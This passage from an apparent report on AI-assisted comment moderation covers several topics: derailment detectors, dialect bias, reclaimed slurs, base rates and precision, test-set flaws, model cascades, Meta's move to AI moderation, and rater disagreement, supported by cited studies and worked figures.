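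In the Bristol case studies, the models made the opposite mistake. They read an accusation of corruption as political opinion and a comment about a cure made from vegetables as a personal story. An instruction to leave opinions alone could therefore make a model miss more claims that commenters phrase as opinions. It would help more to have the model write out any claim it finds in a comment and take no action if it finds none. A moderator can then see whether the model has invented the claim.

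### Derailment

Some comments damage a discussion without saying anything false. Suppose a newspaper reports that the county hospital has missed its cancer treatment targets, and many of the replies ask, "What about the two million they spent on the mayor's new office?" The office may really have cost two million, but if enough people ask about it, people stop discussing the hospital. Disinformation campaigns use this tactic deliberately.

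Krykoniuk and colleagues labelled 1,684 pairs of messages from the comment sections of 50 BBC News videos published in 2023. A rater scored how far each reply strayed from the subject of the message before it, from 1 (fully on topic) to 5 (fully derailed), and marked which of 25 strategies it used, such as irony, personal attack or red herring (an irrelevant point that diverts attention). The scale's examples are all replies to a comment about bananas being rich in potassium. One that agrees and mentions fruit salad scores 1, one about the Arabic origin of the word "potassium" scores 4, and one about melting ice caps scores 5.

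In *Using LLMs to identify discourse derailment as a potential cue for disinformation* (2026), the same researchers describe a detector that has a language model write likely replies to a message, then compares them with the real reply. A real reply that is very different from all of them is likely to be a derailment. The method needs no list of suspicious words, which is an advantage now that anyone can use a language model to reword a message. The detector did better than several simpler methods, and it agreed with the human labels almost as closely as people agreed with each other.

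People agree only moderately on such labels, though. Three researchers who labelled 200 pairs while preparing the data agreed 88% of the time on average, but a high percentage is easy to reach because most strategies are absent from most comments. On a measure that corrects for chance, only 14 of the variables scored above 0.4, the threshold for good agreement. A single person then labelled the final data, which made the labels consistent but tied them to one reader's judgement.

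Krykoniuk and colleagues also found that the detector relied on different cues from the human raters, which introduced some bias, and they stress that derailment can be benign. Conversations wander, and a joke can look like a change of subject. Under a video about Al Gore's climate predictions, one user wrote that all of them were wrong, and another replied that he "was right about manbearpig though". The reply refers to an episode of the cartoon *South Park* in which Gore warns of a monster that turns out to be real, so anyone who knows the episode can see that the comment is on topic.

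A system that measures surprise will probably wrongly flag people most often when the model knows little about their references, slang or concerns. In a thread about a hospital, an unexpected reply about the mayor's office may be the most important comment if money for the office came out of the hospital's budget. The system is better suited to detecting dozens of accounts steering a thread towards one subject than to judging a single comment.

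### Dialect

In an early study of biased moderation, published in 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that raters in several widely used collections of labelled tweets had more often marked tweets with features of African American English as toxic. Models trained on those labels learned the association and were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Raters who were told a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to mark it as offensive, so part of the bias came from people misreading the tweets.

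A model working from instructions alone does not learn from the same labels as those small classifiers, but it can acquire the bias in other ways. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews evidence of this at several stages of building a language model. The filters that clean up training text remove a disproportionate share of African American English. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often give higher scores to other varieties and are on average 4% less accurate on text close to African American English. Harmful-content detectors still flag such text disproportionately, even when it does not mention the writer's race.

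According to the same review, the bias is easy to overlook because language models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. A platform that asked its model about racial attitudes would therefore get reassuring answers and find the problem only by testing how the model treats real comments.

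Dialect can also affect how well a language model reasons when it is prompted to moderate comments. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) gave language models equivalent prompts in African American English and Standard American English. The models reasoned less accurately on the African American English prompts, and their explanations differed in sophistication and readability. The researchers also found ways to narrow the gap without making the models worse overall.

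Training a model on more dialect text may not solve the problem. In *DiaLLM*, models scored 3 to 12 points lower on GLUE, a standard set of English comprehension tests, after each stage of adaptation to regional English than before. A simpler step would be to tell the model in the prompt which dialect a comment may be in, as Sap's team told its raters, though this might not work on a model as it did on people.

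### Reclaimed slurs

Some members of a group use slurs for that group among themselves, as a sign of solidarity or pride. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied how people in such groups read these words online. They took 100 posts for each of three slurs, the n-word, the f-word and the b-word, and had Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters label them. Raters decided whether each post was derogatory, whom it was aimed at, and whether a moderation system should report it as hate speech. They answered the last question twice, once assuming that the person posting belonged to the group and once assuming that they did not.

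Raters from the same group agreed very little. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and researchers usually call 0.80 high, agreement averaged 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. Agreement was highest on whether a post was derogatory, where it reached at most 0.33. Two raters gave opposite answers about a post mentioning a "lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense.

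There were only 21 raters, six to nine for each slur. All came from networks for people who work in AI, and they received no training in the task. Training might have raised their agreement somewhat. But they disagreed even though they were probably more alike in education and work than their communities are, so one member's reading of a slur can't be assumed to represent the group's.

The researchers then compared the raters' judgments with the score for attacks on identity from Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer. The table gives the average distance between that score and the share of raters who wanted the post reported, where zero is a perfect match.

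| | Author assumed to be in the group | Author assumed to be outside it |
|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Part of each distance between Perspective's score and the raters' answers is sampling noise. If half of a community would report a post, the share among six sampled raters will differ from half by 0.16 on average, so even a perfect score would appear to be off by about that much. On posts containing the n-word, Perspective matched the raters about as closely as this noise allows when they imagined an author who was not Black, but the mismatch was far too large to be noise when they imagined a Black author. Perspective scored every such post at 0.40 or higher, regardless of its other content.

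The largest disagreements between Perspective and the raters involve familiar errors. Perspective gave a very high score to a British post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once because the slang word for cigarettes is also a homophobic slur. It also misread a paraphrase of lyrics by the rapper Noname and a post that condemned people who use slurs by imitating them. It scored that last post 0.62 higher than the share of raters who wanted it reported, again failing to distinguish using words from mentioning them.

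Chance and colleagues selected the posts partly with a second toxicity classifier, keeping those it rated either very toxic or not toxic, so the gaps on ordinary posts may be smaller. Perspective is also an older kind of system, and a language model would probably recognise the references to cigarettes. It would still lack the information that changed the raters' answers most, which is who wrote the post. A platform could get that information only by asking users about their race or sexuality, or by guessing, and both would be bad ways to decide who may use a word.

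### Languages with less training text

Models are usually trained on far more English than any other language, and moderators have fewer labelled comments, fact-checks and reliable web pages in most other languages. Part of the resulting disadvantage in those languages comes from outside the model. When asked about the BBC's Hindi news, chatbots generally interpreted the questions correctly and did worse mainly because they retrieved English pages.

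Misinformation in Dari is harder to detect. ParsBERT, the best classifier in the study by Baktash and colleagues, had already been trained on Persian, a closely related language with more text available, but it still missed a third of the misinformation. This kind of training isn't possible for languages that have no close relative with plenty of text.

Results like these are hard to compare with results in English. In *SPOT*, fine-tuned classifiers beat prompted language models by more than ten points of F1 on French comments. Fine-tuned classifiers also beat prompted models on the English Reddit comments that Lee and colleagues collected, so the gap on French comments may have little to do with the language. Measuring the effect of language would require the same comments in several languages, labeled by people who speak them.

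Translation alone would not provide that, because people in different places also read comments differently. Chance and colleagues cite research in which raters from different countries disagreed substantially about hate speech, partly because they interpreted sarcasm differently. Similarly, the researchers who built the derailment data used only English messages because strategies for steering a discussion may vary between languages, so their detector's results apply only to English.

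For now, a publisher working in a smaller language would do better to test a model on a few hundred comments labeled by local speakers than to rely on the model's English scores. If the prompted model does badly, the publisher can train a small classifier on the same comments.

### From slurs to false claims

Classifiers called tweets in African American English offensive up to twice as often as other tweets, but this finding can't be carried over to misinformation. Toxicity scores depend on how a comment sounds, whereas a verdict on a claim should depend on whether the claim is true. "The flu jab don't do nothing" and "The flu vaccine has no effect" make the same false claim, and a system that rewrites comments as plain claims before looking for evidence will search for the same thing in both cases. The reclaimed-slur results carry over even less, because the raters disagreed about what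 is offensive, which evidence can't settle.

A comment's dialect can still matter before and after the model judges whether the claim is true, because the model has to work out what the comment claims and whether the writer believes it, and both steps use the original wording. A double negative, an unfamiliar idiom or a local joke can make a model mistake a denial for support. If models reason less accurately about prompts in African American English, they may make more of these mistakes on comments written in that dialect. Fine-tuned classifiers can also have the problem that Sap's team identified, because they learn from raters who may misread a dialect.

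Even a modest difference in error rates between dialects would matter to the people wrongly flagged. Suppose a hypothetical system checks 1,000 comments in each of two dialects, and 50 in each spread a false claim. The system catches 40 of the 50 in both dialects, but it wrongly flags 2% of the other comments in one dialect and 4% in the other. It therefore wrongly flags 19 comments in the first dialect and 38 in the second, and its precision is 0.68 and 0.51 respectively. A platform that reported only the precision for all 2,000 comments, 0.58, would miss this difference.

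A platform can look for such a gap between dialects without knowing anything about its users. It needs speakers of each dialect to write the same comments in their own way, some spreading a claim, some mocking it and some quoting it to object. The platform then counts how often the system's answer changes with the wording.

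## Do good test results carry over to a live platform?

Systems usually perform worse on a live platform than in tests, mainly because misinformation is much rarer among live comments than in test sets. When misinformation is rare, even a system that seldom errs can make more wrong flags than right ones. Test sets also differ from live comments in their topics, dates and style. Most of these differences make the models look better than they are, but a few make them look worse.

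### Rare misinformation, many false alarms

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 comments a day and 1% of them spread misinformation. A system with a recall of 80% that wrongly flags 5% of the other comments would catch 800 of the 1,000 misinformation comments, but it would also flag 4,950 of the other 99,000. Only 800 of its 5,750 flags would be correct, a precision of about 14%.

The same system does much better where misinformation is common:

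| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
| 5% | 4,000 | 4,750 | 46% |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

If *r* is recall, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the share of innocent comments that the system flags, then:

precision = *r* × *b* ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When the base rate is low, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than raising recall does. At a 1% base rate, raising recall from 80% to 100% would lift precision only from 14% to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate *f* from 5% to 0.5% would lift it from 14% to 62%.

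Most test sets belong near the top of the table. In the balanced Reddit test set that Lee and colleagues used, a third of the comments spread the claim. Rates on live platforms can be far lower, at least for other kinds of harmful content. TechRound reports that bullying made up 0.07 to 0.08% of the content people viewed on Facebook in early 2025, and violent and graphic material about 0.09%. These figures cover what users saw after Meta had removed some content, so the rate among new posts is probably higher.

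The base rate also varies within a platform. A false claim may appear in a fifth of the replies to one news story and in none of the comments on a recipe. A platform can therefore raise the system's precision by running it only on threads where a known false claim is circulating.

False alarms also distort estimates of the base rate. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and a model wrongly flags 1% of the rest in a random sample, the estimated rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a working system that uses language models to estimate base rates. Its developers chose their prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping recall at an acceptable level.

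### Moving the threshold

Many classifiers score each comment and flag those above a threshold that the operator chooses. The table shows a hypothetical system at four thresholds, again with 100,000 comments and a base rate of 1%.

| Threshold | Recall | Innocent comments flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 15% | 950 | 14,850 | 6% |
| Medium | 80% | 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% |
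| High | 50% | 0.5% | 500 | 495 | 50% |
| Very high | 20% | 0.05% | 200 | about 50 | 80% |

Raising the threshold makes the system flag fewer acceptable comments by mistake but miss more misleading or harmful ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Neither change makes the system better at telling the two apart. A platform that deletes comments automatically needs the very high threshold, and even then one deletion in five is wrong. A platform with human reviewers can also send them the comments that score a little lower.

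Changing filters to reduce wrongful takedowns can let more harmful content through. TechRound reports that the share of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose in early 2025, and that Meta attributed part of the rise to such changes.

A model that raises few false alarms may also miss serious cases. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models as moderators, gives the example of a statement that disabled children should be kept out of public schools. The statement contains no slur. OLMo-2-7B, which seldom raises false alarms, did not flag it, but two other small models did.

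A prompted model that answers only "yes" or "no" gives its operator no score to adjust. The operator can request a confidence rating, but the OpenAI models in the Bristol study often gave high ratings to wrong judgments about a writer's intent. The operator can also reword the prompt, though the effect is hard to predict.

### Conspiracy videos on YouTube

In *Evaluating AI capabilities in detecting conspiracy theories on YouTube*, La Rocca, Corso and Pierri (2025) tested open models on 2,515 videos. Human raters had labelled 897 of them (36%) as conspiracy content. The models read each video's title, description, transcript and up to 20 of its top comments, then classified it as conspiracy content or not from instructions alone. The researchers also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small classifier, on part of the data.

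The first three columns below give their figures. The last column uses the formula above with a base rate of 5%, which they consider an upper limit for YouTube.

| Model | Recall | Precision, 36% conspiracy | Precision, 50% conspiracy | Precision, 5% conspiracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 96.8% | 42.1% | 56.7% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.9% | 55.9% | 69.7% | 11% |
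| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 85.2% | 61.8% | 74.5% | 13% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 67.4% | 64.5% | 76.7% | 15% |
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 63.3% | 69.5% | not tested | 16% |

Most of the language models had high recall and low precision. Gemma found nearly all the conspiracy videos, but more than half of its flags were wrong even on the original test set. Rewording the prompt traded recall against precision, as changing a threshold would, but the direction differed between models. Adding a definition of a conspiracy theory raised Mistral's recall from 67% to 89% and cut its precision to 52%. The same definition lowered the largest Llama's recall from 92% to 85% and raised its precision from 57% to 62%.

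The researchers also compared each model with a program that never flags anything. If false alarms and missed conspiracy videos are equally bad, the largest Llama beat that program on the original test set, with about a third fewer errors. If only 5% of videos are conspiracy videos, every model does worse than the program. Among 1,000 videos, the program would then make 50 errors, RoBERTa about 183 and the largest Llama about 285.

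The two kinds of error are seldom equally harmful, however. At that base rate, the Llama model makes about six and a half wrong flags for each right one, so it is worth using only if missing a conspiracy video is at least six and a half times as bad as flagging an innocent one. That is plausible if a reviewer checks each flag, but hard to defend if the system deletes the flagged videos.

The 5% figures are probably too pessimistic, because they are calculated as if innocent videos on YouTube were as confusing as those in the test set. The test videos came from channels already linked to conspiracy theories, so even the innocent ones tended to resemble conspiracy content. When La Rocca and colleagues ran their three best models on 6,943 English videos from a random sample of freely licensed ones, the models classed only 1.6% as conspiracy content. If the largest Llama had wrongly flagged 29%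 of innocent videos, as it did in the test, it would have flagged about 2,000.

Precision was still low on the videos the researchers labelled, which were only those on which Llama and Mistral disagreed. Judging by the published scores, Llama was right on 12 of the 28 videos that it alone flagged, and Mistral on 3 of 40. The two raters also often disagreed with each other (kappa 0.33). The freely licensed sample contains a larger share of educational videos than YouTube as a whole, so false alarms may be more common elsewhere.

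### Labels that a program can guess

A high score can also come from a flaw in the test set. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, collected 75 misinformation datasets and examined 45 of them closely. To look for such flaws, they trained a simple classifier that used only which of a dataset's 40 most frequent words each item contained. In 12 datasets, it predicted the labels far better than chance.

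One of these was TruthSeeker2023, a set of tweets. Nearly all its tweets that mention politicians are labelled false, though the labels vary more for tweets that mention Trump. Tweets containing words such as "vaccines" and "Michigan" also tend to be labelled false, while those containing "marijuana" and "wealth" tend to be labelled true. A model trained on this data could learn to label every tweet about vaccines false, including accurate ones.

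Posting times can also reveal the labels. On Twitter15 and Twitter16, two older datasets, a classifier given only the approximate time of each tweet reached an F1 of more than 80%, because true and false items came from different periods. GPT-4, which read the tweets but was not trained on the labels, scored 67% at best. A fine-tuned classifier that beats GPT-4 on these datasets may therefore have learned when the tweets were posted, not how to tell true claims from false ones.

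Many test claims also lack the information needed to judge them. Eight experts reviewed 1,230 claims from 29 datasets and found that at least half could not be assessed without a search. Some could not be assessed even with a search, such as a claim about what "the senator" said that doesn't name the senator. Scores on such claims partly reflect luck or shortcuts.

But Thibault and colleagues also found a flaw in one dataset that makes models look worse. They had two experts read GPT-4's explanations for 100 answers that the dataset's labels marked as wrong. The experts agreed that 55 of the explanations were valid and 30 were not. In some cases the claim was true as written, and the fact-checker had rated it false because of a video that the dataset left out. Of 100 answers marked as right, the experts agreed that only one had an invalid explanation. The researchers recommend that anyone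 testing a system read at least 25 of its right answers and 25 of its wrong ones, which takes an afternoon and would have exposed most of these problems.

Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 248 papers on misinformation detection. They found that the tasks often differed from those that platforms face, and that researchers often tested models on data that was not independent of the training data. Their doubts about fully automated detection concern older models, but their criticism of the tests still applies.

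### Facts that change after training

The labels in a fixed test set reflect what was true when somebody assigned them. A model can later make mistakes by relying on an outdated rule or figure, as some chatbots did in Full Fact's daily tests.

Searching for current information can make up for a model's outdated knowledge, but a system that doesn't search for every claim has to identify which ones need a search. The developer's stated training cutoff is a poor guide. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on events with known dates and found that their real cutoffs could differ from the stated ones by months or years. A single model can also have several partial cutoffs, because different phases of training add different knowledge. Smaller models had less knowledge of time-sensitive subjects and were less likely to decline questions about events after their cutoff. These weaknesses matter for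 moderation because platforms have good reason to use small models for most comments.

A model's internal activity may be a better guide. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a simple detector on the activations of six models to predict whether a fact had changed since training. On questions about years after the training cutoff, its scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores were higher when earlier years were included, probably in part because the detector could use the year in the question as a clue. A platform that runs its own model could use this kind of signal to decide when to search, but one that rents a model through a programming interface usually can't see its activations.

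### News text and users' own posts

Datasets described as "social media" are often mostly news headlines that people have shared. Belanger (2026), in *Rethinking Misinformation Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, tested whether this hides models' weaknesses in judging what users write themselves. Belanger collected 516 claims in users' own words and 516 from news text, mostly from the social networks Bluesky and Truth Social. Each set covered health, politics and war equally and had as many true claims as false ones.

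Six open language models with up to 70 billion parameters judged the claims from memory. Belanger also fine-tuned three small BERT-family classifiers on 70% of the claims and tested them on the rest.

| | True claims called false | False claims called true |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, news text | 26.6% | 23.8% |
| Language models, users' posts | 32.0% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuned classifiers, news text | 16.9% | 27.4% |
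| Fine-tuned classifiers, users' posts | 27.8% | 22.9% |

The thesis defines a "positive" as a true claim in one chapter and as misinformation in another, so the two columns may be swapped. Either way, the language models made more errors of both kinds on users' posts. If the columns are right, the fine-tuned classifiers were also much more likely to call a true claim false when an ordinary user had written it. Belanger suggests that the classifiers had learned to treat the style of institutional journalism as a sign of truth.

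Giving the models four worked examples raised their accuracy on health claims from 76% to 88% for news text, but only from 70% to 77% for users' posts, which widened the gap from 6 to 11 points. On political claims, the examples made the models slightly more accurate on users' posts than on news. Belanger thinks that political news has come to sound more like its partisan readers, but did not test this explanation. The users' claims may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to style. The claims varied much more in difficulty than the six models varied in ability, so the choice of test claims can affect a score more than the choice among these models.

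The gap on live comments is probably larger. Belanger kept only English posts with a claim that was clearly true or clearly false, while comment sections are full of half-truths, jokes and replies that make no sense out of context. A publisher should therefore test a system on a random sample of its own comments. The sample must be large because, if 1% of comments spread misinformation, a thousand comments will contain only about ten that do.

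### Screening with a cheap model first

Platforms can reduce costs and false alarms with a cascade, in which a cheap model screens every comment and passes only the suspicious ones to a better model or a person.

A small classifier can screen the same 100,000 comments before a large model reads any of them. At the low threshold in the table above, it passes on 15,800 comments, including 950 of the 1,000 that spread misinformation. If the large model then catches 90% of those 950 and wrongly flags 4% of the innocent comments it sees, it would produce 855 correct flags and 594 wrong ones, a precision of 59%. At about $1.50 per 1,000 comments, the large model would cost $24, compared with $150 if it read everything. Reviewers who spend 20 seconds on each flagged comment would need eight hours for these 1,449 flags, compared with 32 hours for the 5,750 flags of the single system.

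This calculation is optimistic in assuming that the large model will wrongly flag only 4% of the harmless comments it receives. Those comments already look harmful, so the actual rate may be higher. If both models misclassify the same sarcastic comments, the second adds little.

Jung, Mittal and colleagues (*MythTriage*, 2025) built a cascade of two models to find eight myths about opioid addiction in YouTube videos, such as the claim that treatment with medication merely replaces one drug with another. They had GPT-4o label 1,466 videos as supporting each myth, opposing it or doing neither, and used the labels to train DeBERTa, a small classifier. DeBERTa then labelled new videos, and the cascade sent a video to GPT-4o if DeBERTa's confidence was low or if DeBERTa had chosen a label that it often got wrong in earlier tests.

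On 305 videos labelled by clinical researchers, GPT-4o's macro-F1 ranged from 0.82 to 0.87 across the myths, DeBERTa's from 0.60 to 0.78 and the cascade's from 0.68 to 0.86. The researchers then ran the cascade on about 164,000 videos that YouTube had recommended, which required 1.3 million labels. They estimated what the other methods would have cost:

| Who labels | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
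| Experts | 8,209 | $59,500 |
| GPT-4o alone | 1,240 | $21,800 |
| Cascade | 300 | $1,282 |

The expert figure is based on the American minimum wage, so real experts would cost far more. The cascade was cheap because it sent only 5.4% of the labels to GPT-4o, compared with between 5% and 67% on the 305 test videos, depending on the myth. Jung and colleagues had chosen the test videos to include many relevant ones, while most recommended videos had nothing to do with opioids and were easy to dismiss. A low base rate therefore makes a cascade cheaper, even though it greatly reduces the precision of a single classifier.

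In a cascade, the small model's confident errors never reach the large model. For the myth that the herbal drug kratom is a safe alternative to opioids, DeBERTa passed only 5% of the test videos to the large model, and the cascade scored 0.81, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o alone. A platform can find such errors by having people check a random sample of the comments that the small model clears.

Large platforms need to divide moderation between models of different sizes, or between models and people. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a cascade in which only some videos reach a large model, because the service receives hundreds of millions of new videos a day. *GMP* (2026), a moderation benchmark, found that GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were among the best models but could be too slow and costly for live use, and concluded that mid-sized models could handle most routine content. *AI vs. Human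 Moderators* (2025) tested how well models decide which videos are suitable for advertisers. It found that people were still more accurate, particularly on complex cases, and suggested that AI do the first screening and people check the results. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

### Meta's move to AI moderation

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models.

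In early tests described in the announcement, the systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while Meta's earlier tools covered about 80 languages. People will still decide the most serious cases, such as appeals by users whose accounts Meta has disabled. None of these results concerns misinformation, and most concern scams and impersonation, where a fake web address or a copied logo can reveal the offender. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the systems would judge comments whose meaning depends on the rest of the thread.

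*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta said in June that AI was doing half of its content review. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a *Financial Times* report that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year and expected to save billions of dollars annually. Meta disputed that cost was the reason, and said that its language models made 13% fewer errors than people when enforcing its rules and caught 10% more violations.

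On 25 November, the *Guardian* published accounts from Meta employees who disagreed, which Dupré (2026) describes in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees said that the AI systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and took down posts that broke no rule. They said that job cuts had left "skeleton teams" and that users had more trouble getting mistakes corrected. According to one employee, even people who knew somebody at Meta struggled to reach anyone able to help. Meta rejected the claim that its moderation was dysfunctional, denied political bias and repeated the 13% and 10% figures.

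*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), another account of the *Guardian* report, adds a count by the group Repro Uncensored. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate. This is consistent with a rise in wrongful removals, but the count covers only the cases the group hears about and does not show how many were mistakes. The 2026 count also starts before March, when the new systems began to arrive.

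### What Meta's figures leave out

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. "13% fewer mistakes" is a relative figure and doesn't give the total number of mistakes. If human reviewers check 10,000 posts a day and get 5% of them wrong, they make 500 mistakes. A model with 13% fewer errors would get 4.35% wrong, but if it is cheap enough to check 100,000 posts a day, it will make 4,350 mistakes. Users would see far more wrongful removals, even though the model was more accurate than the reviewers it replaced.

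An average can also hide a decline in some languages. Suppose that 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes were in English and 10% in other languages. A system that made 20% fewer mistakes in English and 50% more in the others would make 13% fewer overall. Meta's statement that its systems cover the languages of 98% of people online doesn't rule this out, because a system can cover a language and still judge comments in it poorly.

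Meta also gives no base rate with these figures, so nobody outside the company can work out what share of the removals are right. It doesn't identify the model either. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta had used Google's Gemini and then told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta gave the same two figures in June and in November, when it attributed them to "the latest tests", so it is unclear whether they describe the model now in use.

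Data on appeals could fill some of these gaps if Meta published how many users appeal, in which languages and how often they win. But appeals reveal only some errors. People can't appeal if they don't know that the platform has hidden their comment, and one insider told the *Financial Times* that the models do hide harmless posts without users knowing. Appeals against removals also don't reveal false claims that the platform left up. According to heise, Meta trained its models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. Users who seldom appeal, perhaps because the process works badly in their language, would contribute few of those examples.

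The European Union requires more disclosure than Meta's statement provides. Under Article 15 of its Digital Services Act, platforms must regularly publish reports on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break those indicators down by official EU language. Article 20 prohibits platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone.

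An error rate in such a report can still mislead, depending on how the platform calculates it. Suppose a system removes 1,000 comments, 300 of them wrongly, and 60 of the users whose comments were wrongly removed appeal and 50 win. If the platform counts only the removals it reversed, it will report an error rate of 5% when the true rate is 30%. A better method is to have people re-check a random sample of removals, whether or not users appealed, and a second sample of the comments the system left up. Neither Article 15 nor Article 42 requires platforms to report a base rate, which readers would need to compare figures across platforms.

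The language breakdown also leaves out Hindi, Bengali, Arabic and every other language without official status in the EU. APC, a civil society network, warns in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that cuts to safety teams do the most harm in regions where platforms have long been slow to answer appeals and where online abuse has sometimes led quickly to persecution offline.

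In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, argued that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. In July 2026, two of its staff, York and McSherry, conceded in the title of a post, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, that it would not be temporary. Transparency and easy appeals matter more now that a model's decision is often the only one made about a comment.

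## When people disagree about a comment, whose judgement does the model reproduce?

People often disagree about whether a comment is misleading or harmful, and a model's judgements match some people's better than others'. In the largest recent test, language models that were not told whose perspective to take mostly came closest to White and college-educated raters. Telling a model to judge as a member of a minority often moved its answers about offensive comments further from that group's real answers. The researchers did not test misinformation, so applying their results to it is partly a matter of inference.

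### How a majority vote erases a minority

Suppose 100 people rate a comment about a religious minority, and 20 of them belong to that minority. All 20 object to the comment, and so do 8 of the other 80. Only 28 people object, so the majority label is "acceptable". A classifier trained on that label can't learn from it that every rater from the minority objected. If researchers use the label to test a language model, they will mark the model wrong for flagging the comment.

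Datasets often have only five or six ratings per comment. If researchers pick five people at random from this population, there is about a one in three chance that none belongs to the targeted group. There is also a 14% chance that at least three object, so similar comments may get different labels by luck.

In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) measured how much the choice of raters matters, using 501,540 ratings that 16,221 American crowd workers gave to comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. When different people rated the same comments, women were slightly more likely than men to want them removed (33% against 30%). Asian (39%), Black (35%) and Hispanic (33%) raters were all more likely than White raters to want them removed.

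Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators drawn from these raters. For each comment, one team member who had rated it decided whether to remove it, and the researchers calculated how much this reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. They also tried four realistic teams, including one that matched the American population. In all four, Black users got the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users got between 9.3% and 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else.

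Majority voting did not help. When five moderators voted on each comment, Black users remained less protected than White users until about 60% of the moderators were Black.

The version with a single moderator may exaggerate these effects. Each comment had only about five ratings, so the moderator could also be one of the few raters representing their group, and people tend to remove what they find toxic. The pattern was similar in the voting version, where this overlap should matter less because a model predicted most of the votes. The collection also has unusually many comments that people disagree about, so the gaps are probably smaller for ordinary comments.

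### Facts, meaning and harm

Suppose a local newspaper reports on waiting times at a village clinic, and someone comments, "Funny how it got worse the month the hostel opened." Raters could disagree about this comment for three reasons.

Raters may disagree about a fact, such as whether a clinic's waiting times rose in a particular month. The clinic's records can show whether they rose, but a vote among raters can't. If 72% of raters believe that waiting times rose and the records show that they didn't, the other 28% are right.

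People may disagree about what the comment means. Some will take it as blaming the hostel's residents, and others as a remark about a coincidence. The clinic's records don't help settle this, but the rest of the thread might.

People may also disagree about harm. Residents whose windows have been broken may expect more trouble from such a comment than people who have never heard about the damage. That part of the disagreement is also about facts, but how much risk to accept for the sake of open discussion is a question of values.

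Raters still disagree when they are experts or belong to the affected group. Professional fact-checkers often give the same post different verdicts, and members of the same group disagree about reclaimed slurs. A single label such as "misleading" doesn't show whether raters disagreed about truth, meaning or harm, but a platform can ask them about each separately.

Politics affects more than one of these answers. In the study of news articles by Atreja and colleagues, liberals and conservatives each wanted more action against sources on the other side. To test the reasons for such differences, Ruth Appel, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts showed false headlines to Democrats and Republicans in an experiment published in 2023. Even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to call its removal censorship.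 The researchers also found some evidence that Democrats preferred to leave up falsehoods that helped their own party. So if a platform asks raters only whether to remove a post, their answers will reflect their politics as well as their knowledge.

*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reports that warnings from openly partisan fact-checkers made people less likely to believe political misinformation, especially misinformation that suited their own politics. Such warnings can reduce disagreement about facts, but they don't settle whether platforms should remove false posts.

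### Comparing two spreads of ratings

A soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer, not just the majority answer. For the comment about the religious minority, it would be 72% "acceptable" and 28% "not acceptable". This is more informative than the majority label, but it would look the same if 28% of every group had objected. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to record which group each rater belongs to. They can then create separate soft labels for the targeted group, where 100% object, and for everyone else, where 10% do.

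An average can also hide disagreement. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment whose writer hopes certain laws will be struck down and attacks old men who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive).

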